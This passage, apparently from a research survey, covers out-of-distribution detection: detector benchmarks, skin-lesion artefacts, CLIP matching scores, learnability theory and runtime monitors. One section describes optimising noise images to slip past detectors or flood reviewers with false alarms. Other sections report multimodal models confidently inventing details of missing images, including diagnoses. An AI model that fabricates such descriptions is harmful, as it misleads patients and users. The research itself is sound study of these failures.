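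It is unclear why the Mahalanobis distance so often fails to detect blank images. The method in effect fits a simple probability density to the features, and the density models in the previous section also scored a flat image as highly familiar. A blank image may activate so few features that it ends up near the middle of the training data, where no class average is very far away. But this would not explain why the method rejects blank images on some networks.

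### Do newer methods beat softmax confidence?

Softmax confidence is still hard to beat consistently. The next table gives the average share of NINCO images accepted on two networks, then the number of networks on which each method did better than softmax confidence:

| Method | Pretrained vision transformer | ResNet-50 | Better than softmax on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.9% | 72.4% | – |
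| Energy | 36.9% | 77.9% | 11 of 26 |
| ReAct with energy | 38.5% | 97.4% | 14 of 26 |
| Nearest neighbour | 62.7% | 77.9% | 10 of 26 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 27.5% | 85.9% | 15 of 26 |
| ViM | 32.6% | 78.6% | 17 of 26 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 31.2% | 69.5% | 22 of 26 |
| Cosine | 46.0% | 63.0% | 23 of 26 |

Results depend heavily on pretraining. Energy beat softmax confidence on eight of the nine networks pretrained only on ImageNet-21K, but on just one of the twelve trained only on ImageNet-1K. The cosine method is the most reliable in the table. It also did comparatively well on the unit tests, failing several of them on only 7 of the 26 networks.

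ReAct's 97.4% on a ResNet-50 is surprising, because the method worked well on that architecture when Sun and colleagues introduced it. The training recipe is a likely reason. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to about 76%, the level the original recipe reaches, and then got slightly worse on average. The decline was pronounced for ReAct and SCALE and negligible for some other methods. The ResNet-50 in the table is 80.4% accurate, so it was presumably trained with one of the newer recipes.

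Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to techniques such as mixup, which make the features sparser and squeeze the top logits into a narrower range, so that familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Their eight test sets included the unit tests, and results on these artificial images varied more between networks and methods than results on near-OOD photographs. They conclude that no single method is best everywhere, and they think many detectors suit only the standard training recipe on which their inventors tested them.

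Some recent papers do report consistent gains. Liang and colleagues found that LogitGap, their 2025 score, did better than earlier scores in all their settings, most of which used CLIP. Their test sets included NINCO and ImageNet-O, but a fifth of the ImageNet-O images in the audit showed ImageNet classes.

Scores on NINCO have improved since 2023, but a newer test set suggests the problem remains difficult. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for OOD images in the ImageNet validation set. An earlier project had re-examined all 50,000 images and assigned no class to 2,597 of them. Annotators rechecked these and confirmed that 655 show something identifiable outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet labels "electric ray".

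On these images, the best detector for an ordinary supervised classifier had an FPR95 of 64.4%, using a variant of the relative Mahalanobis distance on a network with seven billion weights. For a ResNet-50, the best of 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 80.2%. No tested combination of network and detector got below 51%, even with models that match images to text. One strong network, paired with its best detector for each test set, accepted these images at 3.8 times the rate it accepted NINCO images.

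Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that other test sets may be easier partly because their images come from different sources than the training images. A detector can use differences in how the pictures look instead of recognising an unfamiliar object. But their own set is harder than most real uses, since it contains only images that had already misled ImageNet's labellers. The training images went through similar labelling, so the networks may have learned some of the same mistakes as correct answers.

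### Ink on photographs of skin

ImageNet is unusually varied, so results on it may not carry over to specialised uses. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) notes that detectors with strong results on CIFAR and ImageNet perform worse when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* identifies one cause of uneven results in such domains. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often didn't notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Anthony, Liang and colleagues suspected that detectors also miss unfamiliar things that don't resemble the part of the image the classifier relies on.

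They trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on about 25,000 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. The test photographs contained ink or a colour chart. They labelled these artefacts by colour in 11,355 images, nearly all of them photographs of skin, and sorted the artefacts by how close their colour was to the reddish brown of an average lesion. They then tried 40 detection methods, with 25 training runs for each network design.

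Most methods detected artefacts better if the artefacts resembled the lesions. When an artefact's colour differed from the lesions', methods using features from inside the network lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average, and methods using the network's output or last features lost 1.5. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink.

The averages combine quite different cases. For the nearest-neighbour method, AUROC fell from about 86% for red ink to 70% for green, purple and black ink, but on colour charts it fell only from 91.3% for similar colours to 90.6% for dissimilar ones. Softmax confidence also fell little on the charts, from 57% to 55%, because it was already close to the 50% expected by chance.

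Red artefacts might have differed from black ones in some way besides colour, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts digitally. Detection generally remained better for lesion-like colours. They also tested chest X-rays, where the heart normally looks bright. With networks trained to recognise enlarged hearts, the Mahalanobis distance detected small bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the same method detected dark squares better. This is the strongest evidence that the region the classifier relies on affects detection, because the squares were the same in both versions.

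The likely explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. The changes caused by artefact colour tended to lie along those directions, so even a large change in colour added little to the distance. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several methods, but varying the colours of the training images did not reliably help.

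The missed artefacts matter because the classifier's accuracy was about 9 points lower on photographs with black ink than on clean ones, and 20 points lower with purple ink. The results also go against the usual assumption that inputs are easier to detect the less they resemble the training data.

### Inputs optimised to pass the detector

Benchmarks measure how often a detector fails on a fixed set of images, but an attacker needs only one failure and can search for one. If a detector accepts 0.2% of random noise, someone who generates 1,000 noise images will get about two past it without optimising them.

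Optimisation makes it much easier to find noise that a detector misses. A detector score is computed from the pixels, as a class probability is, so the searches that raised classifiers' confidence on noise can also raise a detector's score. When softmax confidence was the detector, these searches pushed its AUROC far below chance.

Borji's experiments showed that feature-based detectors are vulnerable too, so a fair test has to optimise the images against the detector as well as the classifier. An attacker can also alter ordinary images until the detector flags them, which would flood human reviewers with false alarms.

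Training methods such as ACET and GOOD defend against changes of a limited size, so an attacker who makes larger changes or starts from a different kind of image may still succeed.

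## What counts as unfamiliar for a model trained on much of the internet?

The experiments in the earlier sections all depend on a known training set. Anyone can check that ImageNet-1K has no class for a certain fish. But developers of large language models and multimodal models (which take images as well as text and answer in writing) usually don't publish their training data. The data are also so varied that few things are certain to be missing. Static is unlike anything in CIFAR-10, but the web has many pictures of static captioned as such, and a multimodal model has probably trained on some of them.

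In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) split a language model's uncertainty into parts, including epistemic uncertainty, which researchers usually test on OOD inputs. They found it unclear what would be OOD for a modern language model, so they tested this part on twenty ResNet-50 classifiers instead. The OOD images came from ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in forms such as drawings and sculptures, so even this was a test of covariate shift.

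### Naming the known classes in words

One way around the problem is to define "familiar" by the task instead of the training data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. It turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, or vectors, and training makes the vectors point in similar directions if the sentence describes the image. The cosine of the angle between them measures how well the sentence matches the image.

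To build a detector, the user writes a sentence for each known class, such as "a photo of a cat". *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) then computes the maximum concept matching score,

S(x) = maxₖ e^(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ),

where sₖ is the cosine between the image and the sentence for class k, and τ is a temperature. This is softmax confidence with cosines in place of logits. Suppose a photograph of a cat has cosines of 0.30 with the cat sentence and 0.20 with the dog sentence, while an aeroplane has 0.19 and 0.18. With τ = 1, the cat scores 52.50% and the aeroplane 50.25%, so a threshold between them flags the aeroplane.

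For the method to work, the best match must exceed the average match by more for in-distribution images than for OOD ones. Like any softmax score, the method's score depends only on the differences between the matches, so an image that matches neither sentence well can still score as high as the cat image.

Researchers call this zero-shot detection, which the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) defines as using no in-distribution images, either in training or in use. "OOD" here means outside the user's list, not outside the training data. CLIP was almost certainly trained on thousands of pictures of aeroplanes, and the detector flags this one only because the user left aeroplanes off the list. Adding a sentence about aeroplanes would make the same picture in-distribution without any change to the model.

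The list doesn't settle every case. A street scene may contain both a listed dog and an unlisted bicycle, and users may disagree about whether the detector should accept the image. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds a score for separate regions of the image, so users can adapt the detector to either choice.

The wording of the list also matters. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) gave a large version of CLIP 400 single-colour patches and five options: a human face, an animal face, a cartoon face, an alien face and "none of the above". CLIP matched 86.8% of the patches to the human face. When they rewrote the options so that the last one described actual content, such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face", the figure fell to 0%. "None of the above" is probably a poor match for any picture, because captions rarely describe what a picture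 isn't.

Recent results with matching scores show the usual pattern that near OOD inputs are harder to detect than far ones. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used the cosine between an image and a question to detect images unrelated to the question. With SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, the AUROC was 94.5% when the wrong image came from another field, such as a street sign with a question about a tissue sample, and 79.5% when it came from the same field. For one set of chest X-ray questions paired with the wrong chest X-rays, a score built from CLIP was at chance.

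### What multimodal models write about static

Unlike a classifier with fixed labels, a multimodal model can write "this is noise". In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They asked 1,852 questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a certain finding, such as pneumonia, but replaced every X-ray with the same image of Gaussian noise. They then repeated the test with a photograph of a cat.

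Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 45% of the questions about the noise and 86% of those about the cat, usually explaining for the cat that it could not answer "because there is no chest". With no image, it declined every time. When it did answer, it always answered "No", as did Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to every question, including those about the real X-rays. A classifier that could only answer yes or no labeled 76.6% of the noise displays and 84.0% of the cat displays as diseased.

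"No" is a less alarming answer to static than "Yes", but a doctor would still read it as a sign that the patient doesn't have pneumonia. The prompt asked for a single word, which makes a model less likely to explain that the image is useless. The noise results also come from a single image, and results for classifiers varied a lot depending on how the noise was generated.

A multimodal model that can answer only "yes" or "no" is in effect a classifier with two labels. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the probability that medical models gave to the more likely of the two answers. That probability averaged about 79% with a black image or no image, and 90% with a random medical image unrelated to the question.

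Networks may have trouble with static partly because of how they process images. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) tested eight transformers trained on unlabeled images by giving them white noise. Static has no large-scale structure, but some activations in the last layer formed coherent patterns across the picture. A system built on such a network may therefore receive structure that the image doesn't contain. This can't explain why a model would describe an image that nobody supplied.

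### Descriptions of images that are not there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about images from twenty fields, with the images removed. On average, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and two Claude 4.5 models described details of the missing images, without any sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. The paper calls such descriptions mirages. Adding the kind of instructions benchmarks use raised the mirage rate to 90–100% for most models.

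The invented details included number plates and expiry dates. When repeatedly asked to diagnose medical images that did not exist, Gemini-3-Pro named diseases more often than it reported a normal result. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses, so a patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a cancer diagnosis.

As a small example, *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) asked several models which of four things was visible in an image but gave them no image. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall, and GPT-5 chose a person's arm. A Qwen model answered "Red and white striped wall", which wasn't one of the options.

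Miah and colleagues tested 14 models, including some from 2026, on questions from ten fields. Each question came with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, or a black image. They reported mirages as a share of all inputs, which cannot exceed 75% because a quarter of the images were right. The table converts their figures to a share of the wrong and black images:

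| Model | Answered without doubt, ordinary prompt | Judged the image relevant when asked to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 100% | 79% |
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 100% | 100% |

The stronger models could usually tell that an image was wrong or blank when prompted to check, but they rarely mentioned it otherwise. The weakest could not tell even when asked to check.

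The middle column probably makes the models look worse than they are. The judge, another language model, checked only for expressions of uncertainty, so a model that accurately described a wrong image still counted as having a mirage. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a caption of the image that the model had received. Under this judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had mirages on 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images from the same field and 24% of wrong images from other fields. These rates are probably still too high, because human annotators rejected about 40% of the judge's mirage verdicts in a sample.

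Small changes in a prompt's wording can determine whether a mirage appears. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model received a black image and a sentence about a woman sewing. It answered one prompt by saying that the image did not provide enough information, but answered another by describing a woman in a red and white plaid shirt at a sewing machine. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-2B labelled all 400 of their plain patches "human" when the prompt described the options as kinds of face, but none when the prompt gave only the options' names. When just asked to describe twenty such patches, it described a person in every one.

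Models are also poor at judging whether a missing input matters. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) withheld either the image or the text, asked models whether restoring it would change their answer, and then restored it. Models rarely reported that their input was insufficient, though they were often right when they did. On some tasks, restoring the input changed most answers.

### Why training does not teach models to decline

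Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the training loss, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct answer A, given a question Q and an image V. A model that ignores the image can do no better than learn how often each answer goes with each question. Its disadvantage compared with a perfect model is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

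Suppose the answer to a type of question is "yes" 95% of the time, and the image always shows the correct answer. A model that uses the image perfectly can reach a loss of 0, while one that ignores the image and always assigns "yes" a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.20. Assigning 50% to each answer gives a loss of 0.69, so a model can make most of the possible improvement without using the image. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks when given no images.

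The loss also doesn't depend on how the model responds to blank or mismatched images, because the training data contain none. This is the same gap that leaves classifiers free to be confident on noise, and Ahmed and colleagues fill it in much the same way as outlier exposure does. They show each training question with its own image, a black image and two kinds of wrong image, and train the model to decline in the last three cases. To see which examples mattered, they retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different combinations:

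| Training examples | Mirages on black images | Mirages on wrong images, same field | Mirages on wrong images, other field | Right images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0% |

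Training on black images removed mirages on those images but made the model worse than the original on wrong images. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about the right images didn't help either. The full method also worked on fields left out of training, but it made the model decline about a fifth of the questions it should have answered. Ahmed and colleagues did not test static, so it is unclear whether a model trained on black images would decline to answer questions about it.

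### Signals that the image is wrong

A model's activations can show that an image is the wrong one for a question even when its answer doesn't. Miah and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probe separated right images from wrong ones with an AUROC of 90%, although the model had answered nearly all the questions about wrong and black images without expressing doubt. Sampling eleven answers and checking whether they agreed in meaning gave an AUROC of only 61%. Answers can agree even when the image is wrong, because a model that answers from the question alone can give the same unsupported answer every time.

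*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) found individual neurons that respond when the text mentions something absent from the image, but the models often still answered as if it were there. As a forum post titled *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* points out, finding a signal in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the signal and checking whether the answer changes.

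### Missing facts and unknown names

The closest text equivalent of image noise is a string of random characters, which a person reading the exchange would notice immediately. A fluent question that the model has no basis for answering is harder to spot.

Vashurin and colleagues made such questions by taking 1,000 short passages and deleting the sentences that contained the answer. They then tested how well uncertainty scores separated the damaged passages from the intact ones. Epistemic uncertainty gave AUROCs of 60% to 71% across three ensembles. Their own method has another model write five plausible versions of the missing facts and measures how much the answer varies between them. It reached 77% to 79%, only slightly better than the 73% to 78% for the ensembles' total uncertainty.

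Questions about people and places allow a more direct test, because a model may or may not have learned about a given name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in a language model's activations, meaning combinations of activations that rise and fall together. They found some that mark names the model can recall facts about and others that mark names it can't. They also showed that the model uses these signals, since strengthening the "unknown" signal could make it refuse questions about well-known names, and strengthening the "known" signal could make it invent facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

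Models may have no comparable signal for invented answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 directions in a small model and found one that produces the opening word of a refusal. The directions most active during wrong answers reflected the question's topic and phrasing, and none of them marked the answer as made up. This fits an earlier explanation that models decline to answer by default and that recognising a name suppresses this default.

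Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, appears to have directions in its activations that promote "I can't answer" and are active by default when a user asks a question. The name "Michael Jordan" seems to activate "known" directions that suppress them, and the model answers "Basketball". The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" leaves them active, and the model declines to name a sport. When researchers artificially activated the "known" directions for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

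The signal can misfire when a question asks for an unfamiliar fact about someone whose name is familiar. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named the AlexNet paper, which Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known" directions were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

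## Does a detector find what is new, or what the model gets wrong?

Someone using the cat-and-dog classifier may want to know whether an image comes from a different source than the training photographs, whether it is odd (meaning here that the network's confidence is low), or whether the network's label is wrong. The answer can be yes to one question and no to another, as these invented examples show.

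| Image and label | Other source? | Odd to the network? | Wrong label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, "dog" with 97% confidence | yes | no | yes |
| Cartoon dog, "dog" with 60% | yes | yes | no |
| Terrier, "cat" with 95% | no | no | yes |
| Cat behind a curtain, "cat" with 60% | no | yes | no |

A post-hoc detector uses only the network's own activations, so it can only measure whether an image looks odd. Researchers usually treat the result as evidence of where the image came from, but people who deploy a classifier mostly care whether its label is wrong.

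### What feature scores and logit scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that no better formula can reliably distinguish inputs that look odd from inputs that come from another source. Feature scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images. Logit scores, such as confidence and energy, measure how unsure the network is about which known label to assign. Neither kind of score is the probability that the input came from another source.

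A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), with dogs as the OOD inputs, shows how feature scores fail. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Logit scores can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it gave real trucks.

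Larger networks fail on certain kinds of images too. The logit scores of networks trained on ImageNet did about as well as chance at detecting that images in the "striped" category of the Textures test set were out-of-distribution. Accepting some of these images may have been correct, because the category includes zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

Logit scores also flag familiar images that are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard next to a mouse, so it is reasonable for a network to divide its probability between them. Li and colleagues tested how well logit scores separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from ImageNet's larger collection whose classes do not overlap with the usual thousand. The AUROC was only about 60%.

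Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the other three logit scores also averaged more than 60%. These are the figures for confidence on three of the networks, where the last is a very large vision transformer pretrained on web images:

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% |
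| ViT-G/14 (DINOv2) | 56.2% | 48.0% |

Using the largest logit instead of confidence lowered the transformer's figures to 44.8% and 34.4%. The Textures result is better than it looks, because the audit described earlier found that about a quarter of the images in that set show an ImageNet class. Even a perfect detector would therefore have an FPR95 of about 24% on that set.

One of their examples uses BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The OOD inputs were sentence pairs based on image captions. All four logit scores had an FPR95 of 95% or more, which is no better than flagging inputs at random. But the same three labels apply to the caption pairs, so this is covariate shift. A user would want the detector to accept these pairs if BART still judges them correctly, and FPR95 does not measure whether BART judges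 them correctly.

Li and colleagues point out that developers design and train image classifiers so that their predictions stay the same under harmless changes, such as moving an object to another part of the picture. As a network gets better at ignoring a change such as fog, its predictions become less useful for detecting that change.

### How much of the difference the features keep

A detector cannot use a difference that the network has discarded. Li and colleagues estimated how much of the difference remains by training a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of OOD photographs, then testing it on new images from both sources. They call this classifier an oracle because, unlike an ordinary detector, it has seen examples of the OOD inputs. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets.

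The oracle's shortfall is only an estimate of how much information the network has discarded, though they call it irreducible. A curved boundary might separate some of the images that a linear classifier confuses with its flat one.

Ordinary detectors do worse than the oracle partly because they have no way to select the features that best separate OOD images from familiar ones. Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 main directions in the combined features of familiar and OOD images, choosing the number that worked best for each OOD set. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. On the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the directions that helped one transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs, so nobody can choose the best directions without knowing what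 the OOD inputs will be.

Combining the two kinds of score did not reliably help either. Adding the Mahalanobis score to confidence, after putting them on the same scale, improved texture detection on some networks but had no clear advantage on the other two OOD sets.

Larger networks do better, but progress is slow. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle was still more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC with ViT-G/14, the largest of twelve networks, and the best of six ordinary detectors was further behind. In a comparison of 54 networks, the AUROC of confidence rose with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Beyond that, it depended more on the pretraining data. It was much higher for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. These networks had already been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes, so their advantage may not carry over to objects that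 are new to them.

Li and colleagues also reject training on outliers, Bayesian methods and generative models as general solutions, for reasons covered in earlier sections.

A gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors can also come from a faulty benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's OOD set included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper still agrees with Li and colleagues that a gap remains on clean benchmarks.

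### When can a detector learn from familiar data alone?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied the problem mathematically. In their setting, a learning algorithm receives only familiar examples and has to produce a classifier that labels familiar inputs and flags all others. If a share α of the inputs in use are OOD, the classifier's risk is

R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

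where R_in is its error rate on familiar inputs and R_out is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. OOD detection is learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the expected risk approaches the lowest that any permitted classifier could achieve. This has to hold for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration.

The algorithm generally cannot succeed if familiar and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose a detector sees only the length of an animal's muzzle. Familiar muzzles are evenly spread between 2 and 10 cm, and OOD muzzles between 6 and 14 cm. The detector should accept anything below 6 cm and flag anything above 10 cm, but half of each group lies in between. The risk depends on what it does there:

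| Share of OOD inputs | Accept from 6 to 10 cm | Flag from 6 to 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The best choice depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the training examples are the same whether those inputs are common or rare. An algorithm that sees only the training examples therefore cannot make the right choice in both cases.

OOD detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap, because any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples and the algorithm can't determine which kind of input will fall in them. Fang and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks, OOD detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 images, so the theorem guarantees little about training sets of realistic size.

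Fang and colleagues show that detecting far OOD inputs, which they define as lying at least a fixed distance from all familiar ones, is learnable under suitable conditions. Near OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and detecting them may then not be learnable. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extended the theory to fit the usual evaluation measures.

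*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more optimistic result by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the number of training examples needed can differ from one distribution to another. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and OOD inputs is not enough to make OOD detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But it becomes learnable if there is also a minimum distance between the two groups, or if the probability density of either group changes smoothly enough.

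Detection is simple if every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It will never accept an OOD input, and it will flag fewer familiar inputs as the training set grows.

This solution requires knowing τ, and it works only if the gap exists in the space where the detector measures distance. In pixel space, two photographs of similar dogs can be far apart, so covering all familiar images would take an enormous training set. In feature space the gap can disappear, as it did for dogs and cats in the three-class network.

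Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. They give ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example of a benchmark with such a separation. The separation is incomplete, though, because the earlier audit found ImageNet classes in ImageNet-O.

### Imperfect scores can still help

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a detector can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing. A detector that misses half of all OOD inputs still stops the other half from getting a wrong label.

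Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), a different group, tested how much an OOD score adds to confidence in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They accepted an input only if both its confidence and its OOD score passed their thresholds. They counted an accepted input as an error if it was OOD or if the classifier got it wrong. The table shows the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient, with ViM as the OOD score. DeiT-B is a vision transformer.

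| Classifier | OOD inputs | Confidence alone | Confidence and ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | near | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | far | 36.8% | 32.1% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | near | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | far | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The second score helped more with far OOD inputs than with near ones. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images, so adding a score can never make the result worse.

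A fairer test set the thresholds using CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD inputs, then replaced the photographs with MNIST digits. The measure was F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. F1 was 24.4% with confidence alone, 24.9% with ReAct alone and 26.0% with both. Setting the thresholds on the digits would have given 31.9%, so the choice of thresholds mattered more than adding the second score.

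The threshold can also determine which detector is best. In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on classifiers of internet traffic, which regularly encounter unknown applications, and found that the best method changed with the rejection rate. Rejecting 30% of the traffic instead of 10% improved the detection rate by up to 60%, while the false detection rate could rise by less than 10%.

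### A perfect OOD detector would still miss errors

Guérin and colleagues have a different objection, which would apply even if a detector identified every OOD input. They study runtime monitors, components that discard a model's unsafe predictions while it is in use. In their view, a monitor's real task is to stop wrong predictions, and detecting OOD inputs is only a proxy for that.

"Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need" defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and calls any other input out-of-model-scope. The scope depends on the model, so the same image can be in scope for one network and out of scope for another. Even a perfect OOD detector can therefore reject inputs the model gets right and, more seriously for safety, accept inputs it gets wrong.

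To measure both effects, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true source of each image. They combined each of three familiar datasets with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three with adversarial examples. With two networks per dataset, this made 54 tests.

When the OOD inputs belonged to new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. All the missed errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share with altered images and adversarial examples, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

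They then compared six real monitors on the same tests and found that the rankings depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or OOD inputs. A method called Outside-the-Box, which flags features that fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD inputs. Someone who chooses a monitor by its OOD results could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

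The goal also affects which examples a monitor should learn from. One of the networks tested misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. An OOD detector should still treat those images as familiar, but a monitor meant to catch errors need not treat them as safe. Leaving out misclassified training images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its flags that were correct.

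Other researchers have adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the input comes from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the distinction to systems that use cameras to help aircraft land.

Testers who judge a monitor by how well it detects the model's errors still have to consider unfamiliar inputs, because the result depends on which inputs the test includes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that tests should cover more than new classes, since classifiers also fail on inputs whose correct labels have not changed. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD inputs in tests of error detection.

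### How rare OOD inputs change the result

In most benchmarks, a large share of the test images are OOD. Once a model is deployed, OOD images may be rare, and most of its errors may then occur on familiar inputs.

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. Its detector catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, or 495. Only 80 of its 575 flags (14%) are for OOD inputs.

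Suppose that the classifier gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong, which is another 495, and that these errors are independent of the flags. The detector then flags about 25 of them and misses about 470. It also misses 20 OOD inputs, all of which get a wrong label. About 470 of the 490 errors it misses are therefore on familiar inputs.

The detector lowers the error rate from 5.95% of all answers to 5.2% of those that remain. Even a perfect OOD detector would leave 5.0% wrong, because it would not remove errors on familiar inputs.

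The same detector looks much more useful if half of the inputs are OOD:

| OOD inputs in 10,000 | Flags | Flags for OOD inputs | Errors let through | Of these, on familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 575 | 80 (14%) | 490 | 470 (96%) |
| 5,000 | 4,250 | 4,000 (94%) | 1,238 | 238 (19%) |

With these error rates, a perfect OOD detector would catch 95% of all errors if half of the inputs were OOD, but only 17% if 1% were. Guérin and colleagues' finding that such a detector misses more than 7% of errors therefore understates the problem for systems that rarely receive OOD inputs.

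Assuming that flags and errors are independent is pessimistic, because many detector scores also correlate with errors. If 200 of the 495 flagged familiar inputs were errors, only 315 errors would get through, and 3.3% of the remaining answers would be wrong, which is a lower error rate than perfect OOD detection would give. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, which the next section discusses.

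### Do OOD scores find errors?

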